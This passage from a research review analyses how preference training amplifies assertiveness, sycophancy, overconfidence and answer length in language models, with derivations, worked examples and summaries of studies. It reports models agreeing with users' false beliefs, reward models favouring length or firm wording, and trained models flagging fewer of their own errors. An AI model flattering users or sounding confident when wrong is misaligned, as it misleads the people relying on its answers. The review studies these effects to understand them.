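| Qwen 2.5 14B | 3.05 | 3.14 | 0.95 | 0.40 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 2.67 | 3.20 | 0.97 | 0.17 |

Qwen's base models respond to steering almost as well as its instruct models, while Gemma's base models barely respond. Xu attributes this difference to the instruction data in Qwen's pretraining, which Gemma's pretraining lacked. On this account, models learn the analogy direction in pretraining, and exposure to instructions connects it to what they write.

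The evidence for this is mixed. Finding a direction in every base model proves little by itself, because subtracting the averages for any two differently worded sets of prompts gives some direction. The combined score also penalizes base models heavily for failing to answer the question, because it is a harmonic mean, which one low component pulls down sharply. Gemma's base models had a relevance score of about 1.2, so their combined score could not exceed about 2.4 even with perfect analogies and fluency. Xu acknowledges that the study can't fully separate a failure of steering from a general inability to follow instructions.

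A measure that doesn't depend on relevance gives some support. Steering changed next-token probabilities much less in the Gemma 2 9B base model than in the instruct model. But it changed them even less in Qwen 2.5 32B Instruct, which Xu takes as a sign that the direction was already connected. A small change therefore counts as evidence of a missing connection in one model and of an existing connection in another.

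The similarity figures are also hard to interpret. The ranges of 0.94–0.97 for Qwen and 0.37–0.66 for Gemma are peaks found by searching every combination of layers, over 4,000 of them for the largest Qwen pair. Comparing the same layer in both models of a pair gives 0.17–0.46 for Qwen and 0.31–0.55 for Gemma. Llama has the lowest peak similarity, yet its base model scored higher than any of Gemma's, and Xu lists both Llama and Gemma as having no instruction data in pretraining.

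Gemma's base models may also be more responsive than they look. Lu and colleagues successfully steered the same Gemma 2 27B base model when they gave it a sentence to complete rather than a question to answer. They steered it towards a helpful character rather than towards analogy, but the contrast suggests that the form of the prompt matters. In a related result, *Whether, Not Which* (2026) reports that researchers could detect emotion in the internal activity of base models as reliably as in that of tuned models.

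If Xu is right about instruction data, the finding complicates the elicitation view. A Qwen base model may have learned its confident, helpful manner from example answers written to train assistants, rather than from columnists and textbook authors. Chat models may have written some of those examples, as they did for Olmo 3's fine-tuning. A habit that appears before post-training could therefore come partly from an earlier model's preference training.

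### What the view leaves for preference training

Analogy is only one rhetorical device, and many persuasive answers don't use it. It can clarify a true explanation or make a false one sound plausible. Xu's raters chose among three versions, two of them written to contain an analogy. They preferred one of those two 87% of the time, compared with the 67% expected by chance. But their main task was to score the analogies, and nobody measured whether the analogies made them understand or believe the explanations more. Xu's results also don't show whether hedging and formality work the same way.

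Most of these comparisons are between a base model and a finished chat model, so they can't isolate the effect of the preference stage. LIMA and the imitation-trained models in the token study show that imitation can account for much of the change in style. Sycophancy can also arise before the preference stage, since Sharma and colleagues found that the model that became Claude 2 was already sycophantic when reinforcement learning began. These results don't rule out an additional effect from preference optimization.

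The elicitation view also doesn't explain why a model ends up writing in one style rather than another. Pretraining text includes writing by careful reference librarians and by confident columnists, and something in later training has to favor one over the other. If raters prefer the columnist's style, the elicitation and selection views can both be right, because preference optimization in theory only reweights answers the starting model could already produce. Stronger evidence against the elicitation view would be a preference-trained model that persuaded people better than its base model could with any reasonable prompt.

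The propaganda experiment suggests how much selection alone might add. After Goldstein and colleagues improved the prompts, average agreement among people who read GPT-3's articles was 46.4%. When they counted only the most persuasive of three articles on each topic, it was 52.7%, higher than for the original propaganda. Part of that gain was luck, since the same survey identified the best article and measured its effect. But the model had not changed, and best-of-N sampling with a reward model makes the same kind of choice from many more drafts.

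## What optimizing a reward can and cannot add to a base model

Unlike best-of-N sampling, reinforcement learning changes the model's weights. But in an idealized form, it too only changes how often the model gives each answer, so we can calculate how much a tendency such as assertiveness should increase under a given reward.

### The ideal result of training on a reward

The penalty that keeps RLHF from moving a model too far uses KL divergence. For a trained model π and a starting model π₀ answering the same prompt,

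KL(π ‖ π₀) = the average of log[π(y) / π₀(y)] over answers y written by π

This is zero when the two models give every answer the same probability, and it grows as π favors answers that π₀ rarely gave. Training looks for the π that maximizes

average reward − (1/β) × KL(π ‖ π₀)

A larger β makes the penalty weaker and the optimization stronger. The best possible model is

π_β(y) = π₀(y) × e^(βr(y)) / Z

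Here r(y) is the reward for answer y. The formula multiplies each answer's starting probability by e^(βr), then divides by Z so that the new probabilities add up to 1.

The proof is short. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r(y) = (1/β) × (log[π_β(y) / π₀(y)] + log Z). Substituting this into the quantity that training maximizes turns it into

(1/β) × log Z − (1/β) × KL(π ‖ π_β)

The first term is the same for every π. KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two models are identical, so the maximum is at π = π_β.

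*On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (Li and Liu, 2026) points out that the same formula explains why a habit can appear suddenly. The odds of one answer against another change by a factor of e^(β × reward difference). Suppose an answer starts out 1,000 times less likely than its rival but earns 1 more point of reward. It is still about seven times less likely at β = 5, but eight times more likely at β = 9.

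Papers on DPO use β for the reciprocal of the β used here. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) multiplies the penalty by β, so a larger β means weaker optimization. A β of 2 here corresponds to 0.5 in that paper.

Their π₀ is also normally an instruction-tuned model, so any habits from imitation training are already part of it.

### Why DPO aims at the same result

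Rafailov and colleagues derived DPO from the same formula. They solved it for the reward and put the result into the Bradley–Terry model. Log Z is the same for both answers, so it cancels when that model subtracts one score from the other:

P(A preferred to B) = σ((1/β) × (log[π(A) / π₀(A)] − log[π(B) / π₀(B)]))

DPO adjusts π until these probabilities fit the raters' choices as closely as possible. With enough comparisons that follow the Bradley–Terry model, and a network flexible enough to fit them, it arrives at π_β again. Replacing RLHF with DPO therefore does not remove a bias in the comparisons. If raters choose the firmer of two otherwise equal answers 62% of the time, the reward difference is 0.5, and at β = 2 either method would raise the share of firm answers from 20% to 40%.

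Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* that the two methods are equivalent only under certain conditions. If the starting model strongly favors the answer that raters reject, DPO can reduce its training loss while leaving that answer more likely than the preferred one. But they acknowledge that the ideal RLHF solution can also leave the rejected answer more likely, because RLHF's penalty for moving away from the starting model preserves part of that model's preference.

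### A worked example

Suppose half of a base model's answers to a question are correct, one in five is assertive, and assertive answers are correct as often as plain ones. Training starts directly from this base model, with β = 2.

In the first case, an assertive answer earns a reward of 1 and a plain answer earns 0, whether or not it is correct. Training multiplies the weight of assertive answers by e² ≈ 7.39, so their share becomes

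(0.2 × 7.39) / (0.2 × 7.39 + 0.8) = 65%

Accuracy stays at 50%. In the second case, a correct answer earns 1 in addition to any reward for assertiveness. Accuracy then rises to 88%, and the assertive share is again 65%.

| Kind of answer | Base model | Assertiveness rewarded | Assertiveness and correctness rewarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and assertive | 10% | 32% | 57% |
| Correct and plain | 40% | 18% | 31% |
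| Wrong and assertive | 10% | 32% | 8% |
| Wrong and plain | 40% | 18% | 4% |

In the first case, answers that are both wrong and assertive rise from 10% of the total to 32%. In the second, they fall to 8% because far fewer answers are wrong, but 65% of the remaining wrong answers are assertive, up from 20%.

The false approval rate does not distinguish these cases. If readers accept 80% of assertive wrong answers and 40% of plain ones, the rate rises from 48% to 66% in both. But accepted wrong answers rise from 24% of all answers to 33% in the first case and fall to 8% in the second. A study needs to report accuracy as well as the false approval rate to show whether training leaves users with more mistaken beliefs.

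The assertive share stops at 65% because of the penalty. In the first case, a model that was always assertive would earn the full reward of 1 but lose 0.80 to the penalty, for a net score of 0.20. The base model scores about the same, while a model that is assertive 65% of the time scores 0.41.

The result for accuracy depends on assertiveness and correctness being independent. If assertive answers are more often correct, rewarding style alone can make a model more accurate on average but also more likely to be confidently wrong. Suppose 80% of the base model's assertive answers are correct, compared with 42.5% of its plain ones, so that overall accuracy is still 50%. Rewarding assertiveness alone would then raise accuracy to 67%, but it would also raise the share of all answers that are both assertive and wrong from 4% to 13%.

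### When optimization makes a feature more common

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) prove a general version of this calculation in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*. They study sycophancy, defined as agreeing with a user's false belief, but their theorem holds for any bounded feature of an answer. A bounded feature is a score that stays within fixed limits, such as correctness or assertiveness on a scale from 0 to 1.

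Let g(y) be the feature. The change in its average is

average of g after training − average of g before = Cov(g, e^(βr)) / Z

Training makes the feature more common exactly when its covariance with the weight e^(βr), calculated over the starting model's answers, is positive. This means that answers with more of the feature tend to have larger weights. For example, if longer answers score well and also tend to be assertive, rewarding length will increase assertiveness.

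For a feature that an answer either has or lacks, the change becomes

p × (1 − p) × (m₁ − m₀) / Z

where p is the feature's share before training, m₁ is the average weight of answers with the feature, and m₀ is the average weight of answers without it. In the worked example this is 0.2 × 0.8 × (7.39 − 1) / 2.28, or 45 percentage points, which takes the share from 20% to 65%.

When β is small, only average rewards matter, and the change is approximately

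β × p × (1 − p) × (average reward with the feature − average reward without it)

Under weak optimization, a feature becomes more common if answers that have it score higher on average. In the worked example, this approximation gives an assertive share of 21.6% at β = 0.1, which is almost exactly right. At β = 2 it gives 52%, while the true share is 65%.

The factor p × (1 − p) is the feature's variance in the starting model. It is largest when half the answers have the feature and close to zero when nearly all or nearly none do. Shapira and colleagues conclude that a model has little sycophancy to amplify if it is confident enough in the facts that the user's opinion doesn't affect its answers. But strong optimization can still make a rare feature common. If a feature appears in 1% of answers and earns 1 extra point, its share rises to only 7% at β = 2 but to more than 99% at β = 10.

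The effect need not grow steadily with β, because stronger optimization gives more weight to the few highest-scoring answers. Shapira and colleagues show this with a counterexample, which some made-up numbers can illustrate. Suppose 20% of the base model's answers are assertive and all of these earn a reward of 1, while 99% of the plain answers earn 0 and the other 1% earn 3. Assertive answers score much higher on average, so their share first rises to 36% at β = 1. It then falls to 27% at β = 2 and 6% at β = 3, as the plain answers that earn 3 become more common. Similarly, a few very high-scoring sycophantic answers can come to dominate even if sycophantic answers score worse on average.

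### Choosing the best of N answers

Shapira and colleagues prove a similar result for best-of-N sampling. Let U(y) be the share of the starting model's answers that score no higher than y. Then

average of g after selection − average of g before = N × Cov(g, U^(N−1))

As N grows, U^(N−1) becomes negligible except for answers near the top of the ranking, so the selected answers tend to have the features that are common there. This formula describes the sampling exactly, while π_β describes training only in an ideal case.

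If the reward depends only on assertiveness, best-of-N returns a plain answer only when all N drafts are plain. In the worked example, each draft has an 80% chance of being plain, so the returned answer is assertive with probability 1 − 0.8^N, which is 59% for four drafts and 97% for sixteen. Accuracy again stays at 50%.

Best-of-N depends on the order of the scores, not on the gaps between them. If assertiveness added only 0.01 to the reward instead of 1, the best of four drafts would still be assertive 59% of the time, while ideal training at β = 2 would raise the share of assertive drafts only from 20% to 20.3%. Best-of-N can turn a very slight bias in a reward model into a large effect when nothing else separates the drafts.

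Rewarding correctness as much as assertiveness can still increase the share of answers that are wrong and assertive when there are few drafts to choose from. With four drafts, accuracy rises to 85%, but the share of wrong, assertive answers also rises, from 10% to 13%, because a wrong assertive draft ties with a correct plain one. With sixteen drafts, at least one is usually both correct and assertive, and the share of wrong, assertive answers falls to 4%.

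### Experiments on agreement with users

Shapira and colleagues tested how often a reward favors agreement over correction, using questions with known answers from collections such as TriviaQA and TruthfulQA. In some prompts the user suggested a wrong answer, for instance that muscle turns into fat without exercise. In others the user challenged the model's first answer by asking whether it was sure.

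For each prompt, they generated 128 answers, instructing the model to support the user in half and to put accuracy first in the other half. They then scored the answers with three public reward models ranging from about 0.4 to 7 billion parameters.

Each of the three reward models gave agreeing answers a higher average score than corrections on roughly 30–40% of prompts. The share was slightly higher when the user challenged the model's answer. Optimization should therefore increase sycophancy on those prompts, even though the reward models favor correction on most prompts.

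The researchers tested this prediction with best-of-N sampling from a separate instruction-tuned Llama 3 model. As N grew, sycophancy rose on prompts where the reward model had scored agreement higher and fell on prompts where it had scored correction higher. The theorem guarantees some pattern like this, since the same reward model selected the answers. But the earlier scores were for other models' answers, so the test also shows that a reward model's preference on a given prompt carries over from one model's answers to another's.

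A version of the same Llama model trained with reinforcement learning was more sycophantic than the instruction-tuned version. This is weaker evidence for the mechanism because the team used a publicly released model rather than training one against the reward models they had measured.

Some of the apparent preference for agreement may be a preference for style. Shapira and colleagues note that answers written to support the user may also be more assertive and less hedged. They did not control for this or for length, so the experiment cannot show how much each feature contributed. It also did not measure whether training made answers more assertive.

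One kind of answer can win most of the comparisons used to train a reward model and still get a lower average reward. Suppose 90% of agreeing answers each beat a correction 60% of the time, while the other 10% are so bad that they win only 1% of the time. Agreeing answers win 54% of comparisons overall, but their average reward is lower than the correction's because the bad ones need very low scores to account for how often they lose. Shapira and colleagues prove that, in the ideal case, the average log-odds of winning determine which side has the higher average reward.

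They also derive the smallest correction that would stop training from increasing sycophancy. It penalizes answers that agree with a false belief. If the correction were applied to assertiveness in the worked example, the penalty would equal 1 and cancel the reward. They did not test the correction, and it depends on reliably detecting the unwanted feature during training.

### How training can both elicit and amplify a habit

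These results suggest defining "amplify" and "elicit" separately, though the dispute often treats them as opposites. Training amplifies a feature if the model's answers to the same prompts have it more often after training. Training elicits a behavior if the starting model could already produce it within a stated budget, such as 100 attempts per prompt. In the worked example, training does both, because it raises the share of assertive answers from 20% to 65% and the base model could already write every one of those answers.

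Li and Liu call the behaviors a model can produce within a practical budget its "accessible support". In their terms, training elicits capabilities if it only changes probabilities within this set, and creates them if it enlarges the set. They count many changes of style as elicitation, because the starting model already produces the style reliably. A behavior that is rare in single answers but appears among many samples also counts as elicited, even if training makes it common and test scores jump.

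The budget is necessary because requiring only that an answer be possible under the starting model rules out almost nothing. *The Hidden Link Between RLHF and Contrastive Learning* (2025) argues that RLHF cannot reach an answer to which the starting model gives zero probability. This follows from the formula, since zero multiplied by any weight is zero. But language models give nearly every sequence of tokens some probability, though Zhao (2026) notes in *From Approximation to Emergence* that it may be astronomically small.

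Reweighting can therefore make a combination of features common even if the base model produces each feature separately but almost never all of them together. Suppose persuasive writing has ten independent features, each present in 20% of a base model's answers. About one answer in ten million has all ten. If each feature adds 1 to the reward, ideal training at β = 4 raises the probability of each to 93%, and about half of all answers then have all ten.

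By Li and Liu's definition, this could count as creation with a budget of 100 samples and as elicitation with a budget of a billion. The elicitation view is therefore compatible with a large gain in persuasiveness. The selection and verification views disagree instead about how much reward depends on correctness when the evaluator cannot easily check it.

### Where real training departs from the ideal

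The ideal result assumes that training can set the probability of every answer to every prompt separately. Real networks have limited capacity and use the same weights for all prompts. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) shows that when a network cannot represent the ideal solution, DPO's result depends on how often each pair of answers appears in the data, even with unlimited data. Collecting more comparisons of one kind could then change the model's behavior even if raters' preferences stayed the same.

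Limited capacity also matters when optimization is strong. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) studies rewards that are either 0 or 1. As β grows, the ideal model gives only rewarded answers but keeps their original proportions. In the worked example where only assertiveness is rewarded, every answer would be assertive and half would still be correct.

Dymetman argues that a real network under this pressure tends to collapse onto a few rewarded answers. In a toy case with five possible answers, one model earned the reward 93% of the time and nearly preserved the original proportions. Another earned it 98% of the time but gave a single answer 88% of the time. Strong optimization favored the second model. After such a collapse, accuracy could rise or fall, depending on which answers remained.

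Some recent methods drop the penalty altogether. Without it, a model that is always assertive would earn the same reward whether it was right half the time or never. In the worked example, accuracy stays at 50% only because of the penalty.

Because a network uses the same weights for every prompt, training on some prompts can also change its answers to others. The formula treats each prompt separately, so it implies that rewarding firm answers to easy questions would have no effect on answers to hard ones. A real network might learn to answer every question firmly, or it could equally learn to be firm only when it has good grounds, and the formula cannot be used to predict which.

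The reward model also has to generalize, because it learns from answers that earlier models wrote, while training produces new kinds of answers that raters never compared. Zhao gives the example of raters who prefer detailed answers because the short ones they saw left out important qualifications. A reward model may learn to favor length itself, and training may then produce padding. Overoptimization curves, which measure true quality as the reward rises, show how serious this problem becomes.

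In practice, training can only reinforce answers that the model writes. A very good answer with a one-in-a-billion chance of being written may dominate the formula at high β, yet never appear during training. But each update changes what the model is likely to write next, so a model that has learned one useful step may begin to find solutions that depend on it.

Most of the evidence on whether this happens comes from tasks with checkable results, and *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) describes the question as still debated. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school mathematics problems that a small Qwen model got wrong when it always chose its most likely next token, but got right after reinforcement learning. The original model solved all 29 when allowed up to 64 attempts at each. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), reinforcement learning raised first-attempt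 accuracy by about two points but lowered the share of problems solved within 64 attempts by about three. Both results look like reweighting, and the second also suggests some loss of variety.

*KARL* (2026) reports a different result for agents that work through several steps. After three rounds of training, the agent's best score from two attempts was higher than the original model's best from sixteen. The paper presents this as evidence of new abilities. But sixteen attempts is a small number, because a solution with a 1% chance per attempt would be missed about 85% of the time.

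None of these experiments trained a model on human approval or measured persuasion. Base models already write firmly worded sentences, so they do not need training to discover them. Changing someone's mind over a long conversation, where each reply builds on the last, is more like the tasks in *KARL*, and preference training on single answers would give a model little chance to discover a strategy for it.

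## Assertiveness and expressed confidence before and after preference training

A model can become more assertive either by adding strengtheners such as "I'm certain" or by dropping weakeners such as "perhaps". According to the formula for ideal training, both can happen if the reward model scores firmer wording higher. Zhou and colleagues compared models from different stages of training to look for such a change, then examined a reward model and its training data for the cause.

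### Strengtheners and weakeners at each stage

Zhou and colleagues compared three GPT-3 models from OpenAI, treating davinci as the base model, text-davinci-002 as the instruction-tuned model and text-davinci-003 as the RLHF model. They also compared Llama 2 base models with the chat versions, which combine instruction tuning and RLHF. As in their main experiment, they usually asked the models to express their certainty.

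The base and instruction-tuned models used weakeners (expressions of uncertainty) more often than strengtheners (expressions of certainty), while the RLHF models did the opposite. Zhou and colleagues attribute the reversal to RLHF because text-davinci-002, which had been trained on example answers, still used weakeners more often. Hosking and colleagues compared chat models from different companies, so they could not separate the effects of instruction tuning from those of RLHF.

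The GPT-3 family is only one example, though, and OpenAI may have changed more than the training method between models. Zhou and colleagues show the reversal in a chart without percentages, so its size is hard to judge. Not every released model favored strengtheners, either. Among the nine in their main experiment, Claude 2 was fairly balanced, and Llama 2 7B and Claude Instant used more weakeners than strengtheners.

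The prompt also affects how often models express certainty or uncertainty. When asked neither to express certainty nor to explain their reasoning, the released models used a strengthener, a weakener or a similar phrase in only 5% of answers. Base models may also respond less reliably to a request to express certainty.

The released models' wording carried some information about accuracy, but even answers with a strengthener, such as "I'm certain", were right only 53% of the time. Answers with a weakener were right 32% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

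### What the reward model and its data favor

To find the cause, Zhou and colleagues tested a public reward model from OpenAssistant. They gave it questions about capital cities, each with only the opening words of a reply, such as "I think it's". Plain openings scored 4.03 on average, openings expressing certainty scored 0.82, and openings expressing uncertainty scored −1.86.

They then searched for strengtheners and weakeners in four datasets used to train that reward model. Weakeners appeared in 4.47% of preferred answers and 5.02% of rejected ones, and strengtheners appeared in 2.72% and 2.95%. In direct comparisons, raters chose plain text 9% more often than text with strengtheners. They chose text with weakeners 9% less often than plain text and 8% less often than text with strengtheners. In these data, raters slightly penalized hedging but did not favor strong certainty.

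The reward model's preferences were much stronger. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, its average scores imply that a plain opening would beat a strengthener about 96% of the time and a weakener more than 99% of the time. As Bharadwaj and colleagues found with jargon, a reward model can exaggerate a slight tendency in its data. But this test used unfinished replies, which may not have resembled the answers the reward model learned from.

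With these scores, strengtheners can come to outnumber weakeners even as they become rarer. Suppose a starting model opens 60% of its answers plainly, 15% with a strengthener and 25% with a weakener. The table applies the formula for ideal training to these invented shares, using the reward scores above and β = 0.5. It also shows how often people relied on answers with each kind of opening in Zhou and colleagues' experiment on obscure capitals.

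| Opening | Reward score | How often readers relied on it | Share before training | Share after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 4.03 | 86% | 60% | 93% |
| Strengthener | 0.82 | 89% | 15% | 5% |
| Weakener | −1.86 | 10% | 25% | 2% |

Training makes both strengtheners and weakeners rarer, but weakeners decline more. A count that ignored plain statements would show strengtheners overtaking weakeners, which could suggest that the model had started using more strengtheners when it had mostly stopped hedging. At the reliance rates in the table, the share of answers readers rely on would rise from 68% to 85%, even though the model used fewer strengtheners.

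Readers probably take plain statements as confident because people usually hedge when they are unsure. Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues (2025) explain in *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* that listeners expect a cooperative speaker to admit uncertainty. Someone who says "Mo will pass the exam" therefore conveys some confidence without adding "I'm sure". If readers expect the same of a language model, they will take a missing hedge as a sign of knowledge, even when the model rarely hedges.

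Overconfident answers may also make people worse at judging when to rely on a model, even after the overconfidence stops. Zhou and colleagues had people play 50 rounds of a trivia game in which they either relied on a model's answer or chose to look it up, with feedback after each round. In the first 20 rounds, one group saw five wrong answers worded with certainty, while another saw five correct answers worded with uncertainty. In the last 30 rounds, the wording matched the accuracy of the answers for both groups. The group that had seen underconfident answers made the right choice in 98% of those rounds, compared with 86% for the group that had seen overconfident ones. Each group had only 25 people, so the exact gap is uncertain.

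### Confidence stated as a number

Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, asked models to rate their confidence from 0 to 10. They compared two models before and after preference optimization, one trained with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement learning method for RLHF, and the other with DPO. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, the starting models gave a fairly wide range of scores. After either kind of training, the scores were mostly high. Both starting models were already instruction-tuned, so the study includes no pretrained base model.

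Leng and colleagues then tested whether reward models favored high confidence scores. They added a score of 7–10 to one copy of an answer and 0–3 to another. The reward models consistently preferred the copy with the higher score, even when raters had rejected the original answer. This is compatible with the OpenAssistant results, because that reward model also preferred strengtheners to weakeners. However, Leng and colleagues' test did not include a version without a score.

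Next, they ran PPO themselves on Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. To measure how well stated confidence matched accuracy, they used expected calibration error, which sorts answers into groups by confidence:

calibration error = the sum over groups of (group's share of answers) × |accuracy − average confidence|

A calibration error of 0 means, for example, that answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. Leng and colleagues write that PPO made calibration worse, but their results are mixed. When Llama answered without explaining its reasoning, PPO lowered the error on four of six datasets. With Mistral, PPO raised the error on five of six, by less than 0.02 each time.

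Llama's average confidence may have risen even where its calibration error fell. If a model is overconfident in every group, its average confidence equals its accuracy plus its calibration error. On CommonsenseQA, Llama's accuracy rose from 72% to 76% while its calibration error fell from 0.21 to 0.17. Its average confidence would then have risen slightly, from about 93% to 94%. The same calculation gives a small rise on all six datasets. On four of them, accuracy rose more than confidence did, so the error fell.

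The effect was larger when some of the training prompts asked for a confidence score, because the reward model could then reward high scores directly. With these prompts included, the Llama model's results imply an average confidence above 99% on five of the six datasets. It was right on only 10% of the school mathematics problems, which it had to answer without writing out any steps.

Leng and colleagues largely prevented this overconfidence by further training the reward model to reward high confidence in answers that raters had preferred and low confidence in answers that raters had rejected. Llama's calibration error on CommonsenseQA then fell to 0.12, with accuracy at 77%. PPO therefore does not inevitably make models overconfident. But the correction still depends on raters' choices, so it could teach a model to be confident in wrong answers that raters tend to prefer.

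### Recognizing its own mistakes

Preference optimization can also make a model less likely to admit errors when the preferred answers are correct. In *Forward versus Backward*, Nikazad and Ramanujan (2026) used DPO to train two versions of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on school mathematics, one to prefer correct solutions to incorrect ones and the other to prefer correct verdicts on whether a solution was right. The starting model was already a released chat model, so their "before" condition is not a base model.

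Each model solved test problems and then judged its own answers. The original model flagged 67.8% of its errors. The version trained on solutions flagged 44.7%, and even the version trained to give verdicts on answers flagged only 46.3%.

These percentages come from small numbers of errors (40 of 59, 21 of 47 and 19 of 41), and the sets of errors differed. Training on solutions raised accuracy from 83.1% to 86.6%, which may have removed some of the more obvious mistakes and left ones that are harder to spot.

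Training also reduced the share of its own correct answers that the model wrongly flagged, from 13.4% to 10.2% after training on solutions and to 4.3% after training on verdicts. When the original model flagged an answer, it was right about half the time. The model trained on verdicts flagged fewer answers and was right about two-thirds of the time. Whether this is an improvement depends on how harmful a missed error is compared with a false alarm.

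### Wording and internal probabilities

A model also has an internal confidence, the probability it assigns to its answer. Leng and colleagues cite OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 as early evidence that RLHF leaves models overconfident, perhaps because it concentrates probability on fewer answers.

*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) compares the internal calibration of models built from Mistral 7B at different training stages. The base model and the version with only supervised fine-tuning were better calibrated than the version that also went through DPO, which was significantly miscalibrated. The paper attributes this to the loss used in the first two stages, which rewards accurate probabilities. If 60% of similar texts continue with answer A and 40% with answer B, a model minimizes its loss by giving them probabilities of 60% and 40%.

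Preference optimization doesn't aim to match these frequencies. Suppose A has a 60% chance of being right and B a 40% chance, and each answer's reward equals that chance. This reward accurately reflects the evidence, but the formula for ideal training raises the model's probability of answering A from 60% to 69% at β = 2 and to 92% at β = 10. The model becomes overconfident because giving the likelier answer more often earns more reward, so better raters would not remove the effect.

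Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) made a larger comparison in *The Alignment Paradox*, asking five pairs of base and chat models 22,267 factual questions. They measured confidence by the geometric mean of an answer's token probabilities. For Llama 3.1 8B, calibration error rose from 0.018 in the base model to 0.262 in the chat model, and the number of wrong answers with at least 95% confidence rose from 38 to 596. Correct answers with that much confidence also became more common, but the share of all such answers that were wrong rose from about 3% to 11%. *Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) likewise reports that the Llama 3.1 8B base model was well calibrated on MMLU but its post-trained versions were overconfident.

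Prompt format accounts for part of the difference that Huang and colleagues found. In a separate test with Llama 3 8B, the base model made 18 near-certain errors and the chat model made 637. When the chat model received the same plain prompts as the base model, it made 108. The plain prompts removed about 85% of the increase for this pair, about two-thirds for Qwen3 8B and about half for Mistral 7B, although Huang and colleagues attribute most of the increase to changes in the model's weights. Training still seems to have increased near-certain errors in all three pairs, but by much less than the headline figures.

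Huang and colleagues also followed a Llama 3.1 8B model through each stage of post-training. They found that supervised fine-tuning narrowed the range of likely answers, and preference optimization then widened the gap between the top answer and the alternatives. This suggests that both stages contribute to internal overconfidence, whereas in the GPT-3 comparison the wording changed only with RLHF.

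A model's wording can also fail to match its internal confidence. Huang and colleagues asked a DPO version of Tülu 3 to reconsider correct answers it had given with near certainty, and it kept only 1.9% of them. When Zhou and colleagues raised the sampling temperature, which makes less likely words more common, models still used more strengtheners than weakeners.

Ulmer and colleagues describe a 2023 study by Tian and colleagues in which RLHF made internal probabilities less well calibrated but numerical confidence statements better calibrated. A study of token probabilities therefore can't show whether readers will see a more confident answer. Most readers never see the probabilities, so their trust depends on the wording.

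### Open checkpoints and newer models

Researchers could now repeat the GPT-3 comparison with less doubt about the models' origins by using the saved checkpoints of Tülu 3, Olmo 3 or OLMo 2. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) explains that OLMo 2's post-training followed the same stages as Tülu 3's. No one seems to have published a count of strengtheners and weakeners across the stages of these models, including the base versions.

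The closest study of stated confidence, *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs* (Xia, Schoenegger and Roth, 2026), examines which training data influences it. The researchers asked models how likely their answers were to be right. For each answer, they retrieved ten training examples related to its subject and ten that resembled the request for a confidence score, then estimated which had more influence on the stated confidence.

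In the finished OLMo 2 13B model, examples about confidence won more of these comparisons, while in OLMo 2 7B, examples about the subject won more. Xia and colleagues suggest that the larger model may have learned to sound confident without learning when confidence is justified. DPO and reinforcement learning shifted the balance in directions that varied by model but generally didn't reverse it, so pretraining may have had more influence on which kind of example won. The evidence is rough because word matching can miss relevant training examples.

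*This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026) compared open checkpoints from four model families and found that post-training made models in every family more likely to agree with an opinion the user had stated. In OLMo 3.1 32B, the effect of stating an opinion rose from 19 to 42 points, with the sharpest increase at the DPO stage. This shows that DPO can make a modern open model agree with users more, but not that the model's own claims became firmer, since a model can agree tentatively.

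The example answers used for supervised fine-tuning may also affect assertiveness. Ulmer and colleagues searched 10,000 examples from each of four instruction datasets and found more strengtheners than weakeners in all but Tülu 3's. Many of the phrases were ambiguous, but a model trained on one of the other three datasets might become more assertive before preference optimization begins. A repeat of the GPT-3 comparison using only Tülu 3 could miss this effect.

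Evidence that recent chat models hedge more is also limited. Ulmer and colleagues cite a March 2025 test by the *Columbia Journalism Review*, in which chatbots had to identify the source of news excerpts. ChatGPT was wrong 67% of the time but hedged only 7.5% of its answers and never declined to answer. The test includes no comparable figure for an earlier version.

Ulmer and colleagues had six commercial models answer the same trivia questions in different social roles. In a neutral setting, most models expressed their confidence in words, in numbers, or not at all. When speaking as a citizen to a monarch, they almost always expressed it, often in both ways. The models could express uncertainty, but often needed the right prompt. How well their expressed confidence matched their accuracy also varied greatly across roles, so expressing uncertainty more often did not reliably help readers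 identify wrong answers.

Researchers have used preference optimization to train models to express uncertainty more appropriately. LACIE, one method that Ulmer and colleagues describe, pairs a model that answers questions with another that plays the listener. It uses DPO to favor answers based on whether they are correct and whether the listener accepts them. This does not show that developers of widely used chatbots train for appropriate hedging.

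*This Is a Good Paper, Right?* found that adding "right?" to a question did not reduce agreement at any stage of the open models' training, while recent commercial frontier models tended to resist the cue. The paper suggests that the frontier models' developers may have added a training step that the open models lack, but cannot identify it.

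## Length of justification and other rhetorical features

A model can make an answer more convincing without wording it more firmly, for example by giving more reasons, arranging them in a list or using technical terms. Researchers have studied length the most, but its effect is hard to interpret because a longer answer may contain evidence the reader needs or may only look more thorough.

### How length becomes a target

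In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models with PPO on three preference datasets. In WebGPT, people compared paragraph-length answers to questions. In Stack, upvotes determined which technical answer from Stack Exchange was preferred. In RLCD, a model wrote both replies in each pair, using prompts designed to make one more helpful. They started from instruction-tuned models, so the experiment isolates the preference stage.

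The datasets favored length only slightly. Always picking the longer answer would have matched the recorded preference 56% of the time in WebGPT, 60% in Stack and 63% in RLCD. The reward models relied on length much more. When they scored eight answers to the same prompt, the average correlation between score and length was 0.72 for WebGPT, 0.55 for Stack and 0.67 for RLCD.

PPO then made the answers longer on all three datasets. To estimate how much of the gain in reward came from length, Singhal and colleagues sorted answers into 20-token ranges and compared rewards before and after training within each range:

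share of gain not due to length = (average gain among answers of similar length) / (total gain)

They also ran PPO with a reward that ignored content entirely:

reward = 1 − |length / target length − 1|

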